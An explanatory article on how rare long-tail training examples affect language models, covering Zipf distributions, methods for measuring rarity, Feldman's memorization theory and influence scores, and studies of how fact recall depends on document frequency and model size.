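# How rare training examples shape what language models know and can do

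## What are long-tail training examples, and in what sense could they matter more than their number suggests?

Most subjects in a large language model's training text appear only a few times. A long-tail training example is a passage about one of these rare subjects, such as the birthplace of a minor poet, the syntax of a programming language with few users, or a procedure that only a handful of laboratories follow. The name comes from a bar graph of how often each subject appears, ranked from most to least frequent, in which a few tall bars are followed by a long tail of short ones. Each rare subject makes up very little of the text, but there are so many that together they can make up a large part of it.

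Long-tail training examples may contribute more to a model's knowledge and skills than their number suggests, depending on how we define "rare" and which of three meanings we give to "more".

### How a model learns from text

A *pretraining corpus* is the text from which a model first learns. Developers now take most of it from web crawls. The text is split into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words that the software turns into numbers. *The COUNT* (Magnusson, Smith and Koh, 2026) used a vocabulary of 100,278 tokens. Corpora have grown greatly. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) compares the Brown Corpus, published in 1967 with one million tokens, to FineWeb-Edu, a filtered web corpus from 2024 with 1.4 trillion.

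The model is a large set of adjustable numbers, its *parameters*. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. The *next-token loss* is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, so a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of one in a hundred gives a loss of 4.6. In a *gradient update*, the training software calculates which direction to change each parameter to reduce the average loss on a batch of text, then changes them all slightly. Training repeats this step many thousands of times.

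The one-billion-parameter models of Magnusson and colleagues were trained on batches of about 1.57 million tokens, so a twenty-token sentence made up roughly one part in 79,000 of its batch. An *exposure* is one occasion in training on which the model sees a given fact, sequence or task example. If nothing else in the corpus repeats what the sentence says, that step is the model's only exposure to it. Even within a single step, though, the sentence can influence the parameters more than its share of the text suggests, because a surprising token yields a large gradient, while one the model already predicts well yields almost none.

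After pretraining, developers *fine-tune* the model by training it further on a much smaller, selected set of examples. The Allen Institute for AI used 5.93 trillion tokens to pretrain the 7-billion-parameter version of its Olmo 3 model and 45 billion in post-training (fine-tuning and related stages), according to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026). Olmo 3 has *open weights*, meaning that its developers publish the parameters so anyone can run the model or fine-tune it again. They also publish the training data, which few developers do, so studies of rare examples rely heavily on the Olmo family.

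An amount of training data can be given as a *count*, the absolute number of relevant examples or tokens, or as a *share*, their fraction of all training data. One set of synthetic mathematics problems in *Olmo 3* (2025) has 241 million tokens. That is 0.24% of the 100-billion-token mix used between pretraining and fine-tuning, but only about 0.004% of all the data the developers used. Adding other data to the corpus would lower the set's share without changing its count.

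### Zipf's law and the weight of the tail

Word frequencies follow a pattern called Zipf's law, after the linguist George Zipf. A word's frequency is roughly proportional to one divided by its rank, so the second most common word appears about half as often as the most common, and the third about a third as often. In the Brown Corpus, "the" accounts for nearly 7% of all words and "of" for about 3.5%.

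Suppose that a corpus mentions a million different items and that their frequencies follow this rule exactly. The item at rank $k$ then has the share

$$\frac{1}{k\,H_N}, \qquad H_N = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{N}.$$

For a million items, $H_N$ is about 14.39, and the same sum over the top thousand is about 7.49. The top thousand therefore account for 7.49/14.39, or 52%, of all occurrences, and the other 999,000 items account for 48%. But the item at rank 100,000 accounts for only 0.00007%. In a corpus with a billion mentions, it appears about 700 times, compared with about 69 million for the top item.

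So nearly half the weight lies in items that are individually negligible. That share is sensitive to the assumed distribution, and many real distributions fall faster than one over rank, as one over rank raised to an exponent above 1. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) fitted that exponent to 65,026 concepts in OpenAlex, a catalogue of scholarly works, and got 1.23. With that value, the items beyond the top thousand in the calculation above keep only about 15% of occurrences. The exponent also varied along their ranking, from about 1 among broad fields to 3 or 4 among niche topics, so a single value is a simplification. Increasing the number of distinct items enlarges the tail. With an exponent of 1 and a hundred million items instead of one million, the share beyond the top thousand rises to 61%. To claim that "half the corpus is tail", one therefore has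 to specify the items, the exponent and the cut-off.

The same general shape recurs across datasets. *DKPLM* (2021) reports that the frequencies of named entities (people, places, organisations) in English Wikipedia closely follow a power law. *KALA* (2022) reports that in NewsQA, a dataset of questions about news articles, more than 20,000 of about 60,000 entities appear exactly once, while the broadcaster CNN appears about 20,000 times, nearly as often as all those entities combined. In a 200-billion-token web corpus, *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) found 18,500 sites with more than 1,000 documents each and 14.7 million sites with fewer.

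### What "rare" can apply to

A fact can be rare, and so can a topic, a task, a language or a type of document. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) note in their survey, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, that long-tail knowledge has no agreed definition. They sort the literature into rarity of language or dialect, culture, specialist domain and time period. These kinds of rarity only partly overlap. Football is a common topic, but many facts about reserve players are rare. A page in Sepedi, a South African language with little text online, may contain only facts that English pages repeat constantly. Wettig and colleagues labelled web pages by subject and by format and found that knowing one told them little about the other, so document type is a further dimension of rarity.

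How rare an idea seems also depends on the wording used to search for it. In FineWeb-Edu, Yoneda and colleagues found 838 instances of the phrase "olympics gold medalist" and 95,816 of "olympic gold medalist". Someone who searched only for the first phrase would underestimate how often the idea appears by a factor of more than a hundred.

The gap between wording and content can be even wider for tasks. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched Olmo 3's training data (a 1% sample of the pretraining text and all of the post-training text) for items that pose the same problem as a benchmark question in different words. They found at least one such duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, and for 76% of a set of competition problems from the site CodeForces. Yet they estimate that duplicates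 make up only about 4 items in 10,000. None of the standard decontamination methods that they tried, most of which compare strings of text, removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. A report that a model learned something from a single example is therefore reliable only if the training data was searched thoroughly for paraphrases of that example.

### How researchers measure rarity

The most direct method is to count strings. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) introduced a widely used tool for this. The tool stores a pointer to every position in the corpus and sorts the pointers in dictionary order by the text that follows each one. All occurrences of a phrase are then next to each other in the list, so the tool can count them by finding the first and last and subtracting their positions. On a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, this takes less than 20 milliseconds on average, whatever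 the length of the phrase. Ordinary tables of precomputed counts cannot match this for rare phrases, because they must drop rare entries to stay a manageable size. The largest table of Magnusson and colleagues takes up 797 gigabytes but keeps only contexts that occur at least 265 times.

Counting strings allows very strict definitions of the tail. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) matched entity names against the whole pretraining mix of Olmo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, and drew its "tail" from names that appear exactly once. But this doesn't measure how often a particular fact appears. The one document that contains a name may omit the fact a model is later asked about, and other documents may describe the same person without using that name.

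*Entity co-occurrence* comes closer to counting facts. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) took questions such as which city the poet Dante was born in, and counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The researchers used software that links names to database entries, so "Alighieri" counted as Dante. The method is noisy. When they read 300 of the matched documents, 33% contained enough to answer the question, another 27% contained something relevant to it, and the other 40% were no use. It still worked better than counting only the question's entity or only the answer's. Those counts tracked model accuracy over the full range, but not for pairs that appeared together in fewer than five documents, which are the cases that matter most here.

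To measure how common whole subjects are, researchers train a *topic classifier*, a small model that labels each page. Wettig and colleagues defined 24 topics and 24 formats, had a large language model label sample pages, and trained a 140-million-parameter model to imitate it. On pages where the large model was confident, the small one agreed with it 93.5% of the time on topic and 91.8% on format. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) used a classifier from the same project and found that health made up 8.48% of a filtered web corpus and entertainment 10.26%. Categories this broad describe the common subjects at the head of the distribution. Wettig and colleagues merged less frequent subjects into larger ones, so mathematics, for instance, is counted under science and technology. A classifier with finer categories would have trouble with false positives. If a topic makes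 up one page in a million and the classifier wrongly flags one page in a thousand, it returns about a thousand false hits for every true one.

When a developer keeps its training corpus secret, researchers have to use a proxy for how often a topic appears in it. Smith and colleagues used the number of scholarly works on the topic, and found that *factual recall* (answering from the model's parameters alone, with no documents supplied) improved as that number rose.

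### Three senses of "disproportionate"

One claim, about **total weight**, is that the tail makes up far more of the corpus than any one of its members would suggest. Anyone with an open corpus can check this by counting, though how far it holds depends on the exponent and the unit counted. The claim implies nothing about learning, since millions of near-worthless product pages add to the tail's weight as surely as obscure scholarship does.

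A different claim is that the **effect of a single example** on the behaviour it bears on could be vastly larger when the example is rare. Removing one of ten thousand pages about Dante's birthplace would presumably not change a model's answer, whereas removing the only page about a minor poet's birthplace would leave the model nowhere to learn it. The rare page matters more only if one exposure was enough to teach the model something, which can't be determined by counting pages.

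Researchers test how much training examples matter through *counterfactual retraining*, in which they train a second model without certain data and compare it with the first. Kandpal and colleagues did this with a 4.8-billion-parameter model, removing the documents relevant to a sample of quiz questions, about 30% of the corpus. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents, but hardly changed on those that had few, because the original model mostly got those wrong too. So at that model size, many rare documents had little effect on accuracy. A *memorization score* makes the same comparison for individual examples. It measures how much more likely a model is to get an example right when that example was in its training set. Such evidence is much scarcer than counts because each comparison needs at least one more training run, and most of it comes from models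 far smaller than the leading ones.

**Importance** depends on what the knowledge allows someone to do. The treatment of a rare disease and the production of a nerve agent may take up very little of the web, but both matter more than the plot of a popular film. Badhe and colleagues make the milder point that a fact that is rare on the general web may be foundational in materials science or contract law. Frequency counts do not measure importance. Evidence about it comes from expert judgement and from tests of what a model can help people do, and it is the most contestable of the three.

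A document's effect on a model can differ from the importance of what the model learns. A serial number that appears once may change how a model completes that exact line but matter to no one. A dangerous skill is important, but it may depend mainly on ordinary chemistry that thousands of textbooks teach, in which case any one document has little effect.

That last possibility is directly relevant to *pretraining data filtering*, in which developers remove chosen documents or tokens from the corpus before training. They can filter out a dangerous capability by removing little data if it depends on a small number of specialised documents, but must remove much more if it depends on common ones. *Quality filtering* removes pages that a classifier or rule scores as poor text, whatever their subject, and may unintentionally thin out parts of the tail. *Unlearning* changes the parameters of an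 already trained model so that it loses particular knowledge. If the weights are open, anyone who still has the removed documents can try to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the model on them.

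## Why would a learner need to memorize rare examples?

A single rare example can have a large effect only if the model retains something specific to that example. Machine-learning courses usually present this kind of memorization as a fault. A model *overfits* when it memorizes individual training examples instead of learning the pattern they share, and developers discourage this with *regularization*, typically a penalty on the model's complexity.

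Yet successful classifiers seem to memorize much of their training data. They often get 95–100% of their training examples right but only 50–80% of new ones. The same training methods can get over 90% of training examples right on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, even when researchers replace every label with a random one, leaving no pattern to learn. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) proposed that this happens because, when data has a long tail, a learner can't get close to the lowest possible error without memorizing rare examples, including some that turn out to be useless.

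### The example that appears once

Feldman considers classification, where each input has a label, such as a photograph labelled "bus". The inputs fall into many *subpopulations*, groups of similar inputs with the same label, such as buses seen from the front, buses seen from above, and buses half hidden by a tree. The frequencies of the subpopulations have a long tail, and the learner doesn't know in advance which subpopulations are common. It also can't reliably predict a subpopulation's label before seeing an example from it.

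Suppose the learner now receives $n$ training examples. If a subpopulation supplies many of them, the learner can infer the right label even if one example is mislabelled. If a subpopulation supplies none, the learner has to guess. If a subpopulation supplies exactly one example, which Feldman calls a *singleton*, the learner can either memorize that example's label or ignore it as an accident.

Whether memorizing the label helps depends on how common the subpopulation is. If its frequency is around $1/n$, about one in $n$ future inputs will come from it, and memorizing the label raises accuracy by about $1/n$. If it is far rarer, memorizing the label adds almost nothing to accuracy. The learner has seen only one example in either case, so it can't distinguish the two. Since memorizing a useless singleton does no harm in this setting, the best policy is to memorize every singleton.

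Feldman considers a training set of 50,000 examples. Half of all inputs come from 25,000 subpopulations with a frequency of 1 in 50,000 each, and the other half come from 1.25 billion subpopulations with a frequency of 1 in 2.5 billion each. The training set will then contain about 34,000 singletons (examples that are the only one from their subpopulation), roughly 9,000 from the first group and 25,000 from the second. A learner that gets all of these subpopulations wrong loses about 18 percentage points of accuracy, almost all of it from the first group. If it knew the true frequencies, it could ignore the 25,000 singletons from the second group and lose only about a thousandth of a percentage point.

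The argument also applies when some labels are wrong. As long as a singleton's given label is more likely to be correct than any other label, memorizing it is still the best choice, though the expected gain shrinks as the difference in likelihood shrinks. So a learner that does well on rare cases will also memorize some errors.

### How much accuracy is at stake

Feldman's theorem puts a lower bound on the cost of ignoring singletons:

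$$\text{error} \;\ge\; \text{lowest achievable error} \;+\; \tau_1 \cdot \mathbb{E}[\text{number of singletons the learner fails to fit}].$$

To *fit* an example is to give it the label it has in the training set. The factor $\tau_1$ is

$$\tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]},$$

where $\alpha$ is the frequency of a subpopulation picked at random. The expression $\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}$ is the chance that one particular training example comes from that subpopulation and the other $n-1$ do not. Weighting each possible frequency by this chance gives the average true frequency of the subpopulations that show up exactly once. That is also the expected share of future inputs the learner gets wrong for each singleton it fails to fit.

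Suppose that 10,000 of 50,000 training examples are singletons and that $\tau_1$ is 1/100,000. A learner that fits none of the singletons then has an error at least 10,000 × 1/100,000 = 0.1 above the minimum, which is ten percentage points of accuracy. A learner that guesses between two equally likely labels fits half of the singletons by luck and loses five points.

These numbers are close to what Feldman computed for a Zipf distribution with 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 examples. About 17% of the examples are singletons and $\tau_1$ is about 0.47/$n$, so with ten labels, a learner that merely guesses the labels of singletons loses about 7 percentage points of accuracy. Even the best possible learner gets about 15% of new inputs wrong, because many of them come from subpopulations with no training examples.

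The result is sensitive to the assumed distribution. Replacing the exponent of 1 with Smith and colleagues' 1.23 for scholarly concepts gives about 7.5% singletons and a loss of about 2.6 points instead of 7. A long tail also doesn't guarantee a large loss. Feldman also proved that if every subpopulation's frequency is either well above or far below $1/n$, ignoring singletons causes almost no loss, even when there are many of them. The loss depends on how much of the data comes from subpopulations with frequencies near $1/n$, which are expected to appear about once.

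Limiting memorization also reduces accuracy more for some groups than for others. In another of Feldman's calculations, with 5,000 subpopulations and ten labels, a fixed limit on memorization lowers accuracy by about 1.5 points when there are 50,000 examples and 3.5 points when there are 10,000. If one dataset combines a large group and a small group like these, the same limit therefore lowers accuracy more than twice as much for the small group.

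### Memorization and influence scores

To test any of this, researchers need to know which examples a model has memorized. Feldman defined the *memorization score* of training example $i$, with input $x_i$ and label $y_i$, as

$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr[h(x_i) = y_i \mid \text{trained on } S] - \Pr[h(x_i) = y_i \mid \text{trained on } S \text{ without } i].$$

Here $S$ is the training set, $h$ is the trained model, and the probabilities are over the randomness of training. A score near 1 means the model gets the example right only if it trained on that example. A score near 0 usually means the other examples are enough to predict the label, but it can also mean the model gets the example wrong whether or not it trained on it. The average score over the training set is almost exactly the gap between training accuracy and test accuracy, so a classifier with 98% training accuracy and 70% test accuracy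 has a mean score of about 0.28.

The *influence score* makes the same comparison for a different input. It measures how much more likely the model is to get test example $j$ right when training example $i$ was in the training set:

$$\text{infl}(i,j) = \Pr[h(x'_j) = y'_j \mid \text{trained on } S] - \Pr[h(x'_j) = y'_j \mid \text{trained on } S \text{ without } i].$$

Real photographs hardly ever repeat exactly, so memorizing one helps with new photographs only if the model treats similar ones alike. Feldman had to assume that it does. He proved that this assumption holds for certain linear classifiers and argued that it probably holds for neural networks.

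### Tests on images

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measured both scores on image datasets. They trained each model on a random 70% of the data, using 2,000 models for ImageNet and 4,000 each for CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and MNIST (handwritten digits). For any given example, they could then compare the roughly 70% of models that had trained on it with the 30% that had not. Because every run contributed to the score of every example, this took far fewer runs than leaving out one example at a time, which would have taken millions for 50,000 examples.

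On ImageNet, about 32% of training examples had a memorization score of at least 0.3. Removing them all and retraining lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, while removing the same number of random examples lowered it by about 2.6. The memorized examples therefore contributed modestly more to accuracy than random ones. Among the high-scoring examples, the researchers found unusual but correctly labelled images, ambiguous images and labelling errors, as the theory predicts.

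The influence scores are stronger evidence. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs of training and test examples from the same class in which the training example had a memorization score of at least 0.25 and raised accuracy on the test example by at least 15 percentage points. They found 1,641 such pairs in ImageNet, 1,015 in CIFAR-100 and 35 in MNIST, where the images vary little and each class has many examples. The CIFAR-100 pairs involved 888 test images, nearly 9% of the test set, and 774 of these images each depended on a single training image.

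They then removed the training images in those CIFAR-100 pairs, at most 1,015 out of 50,000. Overall accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. Accuracy on the 888 test images in the pairs fell from 72% to 45%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall drop. So these training images helped almost only with a few closely related test images.

Some of this effect comes from how people collected the data. Pairs with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. But more than 80% of the pairs were below that level, and most of those were similar-looking images from different sources.

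Feldman and Zhang also checked where in the network the memorization happens. When they retrained the whole network, 18,099 CIFAR-100 examples scored above 0.25, compared with 38 when they retrained only the last layer on features from a network that had already seen all the data. Most of the memorization is therefore in the earlier layers, which may affect how hard memorized examples are to remove later.

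### Combining rare pieces

In Feldman's account, a memorized example helps only with inputs from its own subpopulation. *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (Zhou, Ma and Ge, 2025) argues that it can also help with combinations of rare things that never appeared together in training.

The theoretical setting is a linear model. Each example has a few active features out of a very large number, and the target is a weighted sum of those features plus noise. The features' frequencies follow a power law. The model has more weights than there are training examples, and training finds the smallest weights that fit the data best.

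Common features appear often enough for the model to learn their weights accurately. Most examples contain at most one rare feature, so the model can subtract the common features' contribution from the target and attribute the remainder to the rare feature. This recovers the rare feature's weight from a single example, up to the noise in that example. If a test case combines $t$ rare features that each appeared once in training, the expected squared error they add is roughly $t$ times the variance of the noise. A learner that dismissed the remainder as noise would not learn the rare features' weights, so it could not use them to predict the test case.

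Zhou and colleagues then trained small neural networks to predict the sum of the labels in a set of three images. Most images were handwritten digits, but the training data also included ten characters from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten alphabets. Each character had a label from 0 to 9 and appeared only once. Each test input contained two of these characters, which had never appeared together in training.

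Three of the networks processed each image separately before combining the results. Without regularization, they fitted the training data almost perfectly and had a test loss between 0.14 and 0.18. With strong regularization, their training loss rose only slightly, to between 0.02 and 0.05, but their test loss rose to between 0.64 and 2.87. A fourth network, which mixed the three images from its first layer onwards, had a test loss of about 23 either way.

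This shows that memorized pieces can be combined, but under favourable conditions. The test reused the same character images, so the networks didn't have to recognise a new drawing of a rare character. The three successful networks also had the right structure built in, since they handled each image separately. And the theory requires a tail that isn't too heavy, because rare features that often appear together are hard to separate. The power-law exponent must be above 1 for data without noise and above 2 for noisy data, which is much steeper than the 1.23 for scholarly concepts. Feldman's argument, by contrast, is stronger when the tail is heavier. In the calculation above, the penalty for not memorizing was larger with an exponent of 1 than with 1.23.

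### Weak points in the argument

Feldman's argument depends on the learner being unable to tell a useful singleton from a useless one. This holds in the mathematical model because the learner can use only the number of times an example appears. Real examples carry more information. A garbled web page usually looks garbled, even if it appears only once. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) criticises the theory for lumping together rare classes, unusual examples within a class, and noise. It points to proposed diagnostics, such as whether different models agree on an example, that might separate unusual examples from noise. To the extent that these work, a learner could do well while memorizing less noise.

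The argument also applies only where the rest of the data doesn't determine the label. A person's birthday follows from no rule, so a learner has to store it. The sum of two large numbers may be just as rare in the training data, but a learner that knows how to add doesn't need to have seen it. (Memorizing examples can also be a step towards learning such a rule.)

Most memorized examples have no visible benefit. Of the 18,099 highly memorized images in CIFAR-100, at most 1,015, or about 6%, had a large influence on any test image. That probably understates how many are useful, since the test set has only 10,000 images and may not include one similar to each rare training image. Still, a high memorization score shows only that an example affects the model's answer on that same example.

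### From labels to text

A language model predicts the next token instead of a label, so the theory doesn't automatically apply to it. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2020) extends the theory to a simplified next-symbol prediction task. The paper proves that any learner close to the best possible accuracy on that task must store most of the information in whole training examples, even though most of that information is irrelevant to the task.

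Singletons also appear in a result about false statements. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) shows that a *calibrated* model, one whose assigned probabilities match how often things are true, will make up facts at a rate of at least roughly the fraction of training facts that appear exactly once. This follows from the Good–Turing estimate, which uses the number of things seen once to estimate how much remains unseen. The bound covers arbitrary facts such as birthdays, an example from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which notes that some appear only once, perhaps in an obituary. Kalai and Vempala distinguish these from systematic facts, which follow from rules, as *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) notes. Because their result is about facts the model never saw, it gives no evidence that memorizing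 rare ones helps.

The most direct test of Feldman's theory on language tasks is *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (Zheng and Jiang, 2022). Zheng and Jiang fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, to classify the sentiment of film reviews, the topic of questions, and whether one sentence follows from another. The most memorized reviews were unusual. Among negative reviews, the most memorized had 36% positive phrases on average, compared with 23% for all negative reviews. Removing the most memorized 30% of the reviews lowered accuracy by 1.44 points, while removing a random 30% lowered it by 0.70. The other two tasks showed the same pattern.

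These are still classification tasks, and Zheng and Jiang estimated memorization with *influence functions*, which use the curvature of the loss to estimate the effect of removing an example without retraining the model. Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023) report in *SoK* that such estimates often match the results of retraining poorly, especially in large networks. The study's removal experiment is more reliable because it did involve retraining.

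Translation is closer to ordinary text generation. In *Memorisation Cartography*, Dankers, Titov and Hupkes (2023) scored five million sentence pairs for memorization, a million for each of five target languages, by training 40 models per language on random halves of the data. Sentences with rare words tended to have higher scores. For English–Dutch, they also removed groups of examples and retrained the models. Removing highly memorized examples generally did the most damage, particularly to the models' predictions of unlikely words. But the noisiest pairs, such as those where the "translation" was of some other sentence, had low scores because the models failed to learn them even after 100 passes through the data.

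In *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) applied the scores to language models trained from scratch. For each of three text collections, they trained 400 models of about 112 million parameters, each on a random quarter of some two million documents, and measured how often the models predicted the next token correctly. No single training document had more than a tiny influence on a typical test document. The strongest influence, 38 percentage points of accuracy, was between two copies of the same news article. The influence was about 7 points between two reports of the same ice hockey game in slightly different words. Training documents with memorization scores above 0.4 tended to have less influence on test documents, perhaps because many were badly formatted.

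These results therefore provide little evidence that a language model uses a rare document to answer a differently worded question, which knowing a fact would require. Zhang and colleagues suspect that larger models would show such effects. Their models were also trained on every document 60 times, whereas large models usually make far fewer passes over their data. Feldman's theorem quantifies the benefit of fitting a singleton but assumes that the learner can fit it, and the model that Kandpal and colleagues retrained mostly couldn't do the equivalent for rare facts.

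## How does recall of a fact depend on how often it appeared?

A language model answers questions about a fact more reliably when more documents in its training corpus are relevant to that fact. Kandpal and colleagues showed this in 2022 for BLOOM models with up to 176 billion parameters and GPT-Neo models with up to 20 billion, both trained on public data. They counted a document as relevant if it mentioned both the main entity in the question and the answer. This method is noisy, but the trend was still clear.

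The models answered trivia questions without any supporting text. The largest BLOOM model got about 25% right on questions with around ten relevant documents in its corpus, and more than 55% on questions with 10,000, a gain of roughly ten percentage points for each tenfold increase.

Kandpal and colleagues found that questions about obscure things were no harder to understand or answer than others, and that models did badly on them only when they had to rely on memory. In the Natural Questions dataset, five people had answered some of the questions with the relevant Wikipedia page in front of them. The researchers scored each person against the other four and found that people did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. GPT-Neo models showed the same pattern when they were given the paragraph containing the answer.

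How much one more document improves recall depends on the shape of the curve. If accuracy rises by ten points per tenfold increase in relevant documents, going from 10 documents to 11 adds about 0.4 points, while going from 10,000 to 10,001 adds about 0.0004, roughly a thousandth as much. This supports the claim that rare examples have a disproportionate effect, but only as an average over many questions and only where the curve is rising.

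### What happened when researchers removed the documents

A correlation can have other explanations (popular answers may be easier to guess, for example), so Kandpal and colleagues ran the retraining experiment mentioned earlier. Removing documents sharply lowered accuracy on common facts but hardly changed it on rare ones. The researchers trained each model for one pass over C4, a filtered web corpus. To choose what to remove, they grouped trivia questions by number of relevant documents (1 to 10, 10 to 100, and so on), picked 100 questions from each group, and deleted every document relevant to any of them.

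The drop on common facts is good evidence that the documents had caused the original model's success. But the retrained model also took 30% fewer training steps, because its corpus was smaller, and was slightly worse overall, which may account for part of the drop.

The original model had little accuracy to lose on rare facts, so the small change there doesn't mean that rare documents are worthless. The experiment also doesn't compare the effects of single documents, because the researchers removed all of a question's documents at once, which could mean thousands for a common fact and a handful for a rare one.

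In the experiment, a model with 4.8 billion parameters, trained for one pass over the data, mostly failed to answer correctly when it had seen only a few relevant documents. This suggests that one rare document is not usually enough to teach a model a fact. If a larger model can learn from the same few documents, removing them would harm it more, so the effect of a rare document has to be measured at a particular model size.

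### A formula for size and frequency

Smith and colleagues combined model size and topic frequency in one formula. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, which ranged from energy, with 8.6 million works in OpenAlex, to the prevention of school dropout in rural areas, with 32. An automated checker scored each reference by comparing its title, authors, year and other details with scholarly databases and deducting points for contradictions. The researchers multiplied this score by a rating of the reference's relevance to the topic, giving a quality score between 0 and 1. Four people rated a sample of the references and found no fake ones that the checker had accepted.

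For the 16 *dense* models, which use all their parameters for every token, the best fit was

$$\text{quality} = \sigma\left(1.48\log_{10}P + 0.46\log_{10}S - 5.19\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Here $P$ is the number of parameters in billions and $S$ is the number of scholarly works on the topic. The function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The formula gives these scores:

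| Parameters | 100 works | 10,000 works | 1,000,000 works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| 40 billion | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| 400 billion | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.81 |

A model about twice as large can make up for a tenfold drop in the number of works, since $10^{0.46/1.48}$ is about 2.05. At the smallest sizes, frequency makes little difference because the models fail on almost everything. For example, Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters gave nine references on political science, eight of which were the same 1971 book with different publication years.

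The formula comes from a simplified account of how networks store concepts. A network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, which is called *superposition*. When the model retrieves one concept, the overlaps with other concepts add noise. If the directions are nearly random and there are $d$ usable dimensions, the typical overlap between two concepts is about $1/\sqrt{d}$. Smith and colleagues assume that the model recalls a concept when the concept's signal is stronger than this noise, and that the signal grows as $f^b$, where $f$ is the concept's frequency.

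By Zipf's law, the concept at rank $k$ has a frequency proportional to $k^{-a}$. The condition for recall then becomes

$$f^{\,b} > \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad k^{-ab} > d^{-1/2} \quad\Rightarrow\quad k < k^*, \text{ where } k^* \propto d^{\,1/(2ab)}.$$

So the model recalls every concept down to a cut-off rank $k^*$ and none below it. A larger model has more usable dimensions and less noise, which moves the cut-off further down the tail. Now suppose that $d$ grows as a power $g$ of the parameter count, and that the frequency of each concept in a topic grows as a power $h$ of the number of works. The fraction of the topic's concepts that the model recalls is then

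$$Q \propto P^{\,g/(2ab)}\,S^{\,h/a}.$$

Taking the logarithm gives a weighted sum of $\log P$ and $\log S$, as in the fitted formula. The exponent $h$ should be below 1, because new papers on a topic often add new facts instead of repeating old ones. The researchers chose the sigmoid as a convenient way to keep the score between 0 and 1, and it doesn't follow from this argument. Their data can test only the combined exponents, so a good fit doesn't confirm the individual assumptions.

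The formula explains 60% of the variance in quality across the 16 dense models and 24 topics. Model size accounts for 42 percentage points and topic frequency adds 18. Much of the rest probably comes from differences in training. For example, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model scored 0.32, but the Qwen3 model of the same size scored 0.05. Log-linear fits within single model families explain 74–94% of the variance, though each is based on only three to six models.

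If frequency also matters within a topic, small models should recall mainly highly cited papers. The papers that Llama 3.1 recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations for the 8-billion-parameter model and 806 for the 405-billion-parameter model.

All of this evidence is observational. The number of scholarly works is only a proxy for how often a topic appeared in training, and it also affects the difficulty of the task. A model asked for ten different references can choose from more than a million works on climate change but only 32 on rural school dropout. Scholarly references also have a standard format that many other facts lack, so the fitted numbers may not apply to birthdays or technical procedures.

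### Testing models on increasingly obscure facts

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested the effect of model size with 1,400 questions that a model can't answer by reasoning, such as the year a particular museum was founded. Li sorted the questions into seven tiers of obscurity using six "landmark" models of increasing size. The smallest has half a billion parameters, the fifth has about a trillion, and the sixth is Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose size Google hasn't disclosed. Each question belongs to the tier of the first landmark that answers it correctly, and questions that all six get wrong go in the seventh tier.

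Across 93 open-weight models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, average accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size. Size explained 91% of the variance in accuracy. Part of this relationship comes from the method, because Li used models of different sizes to sort the questions. But the fit was almost as good when Li predicted each model's accuracy from a line fitted to the other models, so the sorting alone doesn't explain the relationship.

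The first version of the study attracted attention for its unreliable estimates of the sizes of closed models. In *Sanity Checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) found that 131 of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers, and that the code raised small models' scores by rounding negative tier scores up to zero. Correcting both problems reduced the estimate for GPT-5.5 from about 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. Li agreed that the method couldn't reliably estimate the sizes of closed models. The revised version changes the scoring, removes 89 questions and gives wide ranges. The log-linear relationship with size held up in the check, as did two other findings.

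One of these concerns *mixture-of-experts* models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Total parameters explained 67% of the variance in these models' accuracy, while the parameters active for each token explained 41%. This suggests that rare facts are spread over the whole network. Smith and colleagues found a similar pattern with scholarly references. However, the gap between total and active parameters may be smaller than it looks. Sturb and LawrenceC point out that most of the models have between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, and a range that narrow weakens any correlation. They found that the typical error in predicting a model's size was only about 13% larger for active parameters than for total parameters.

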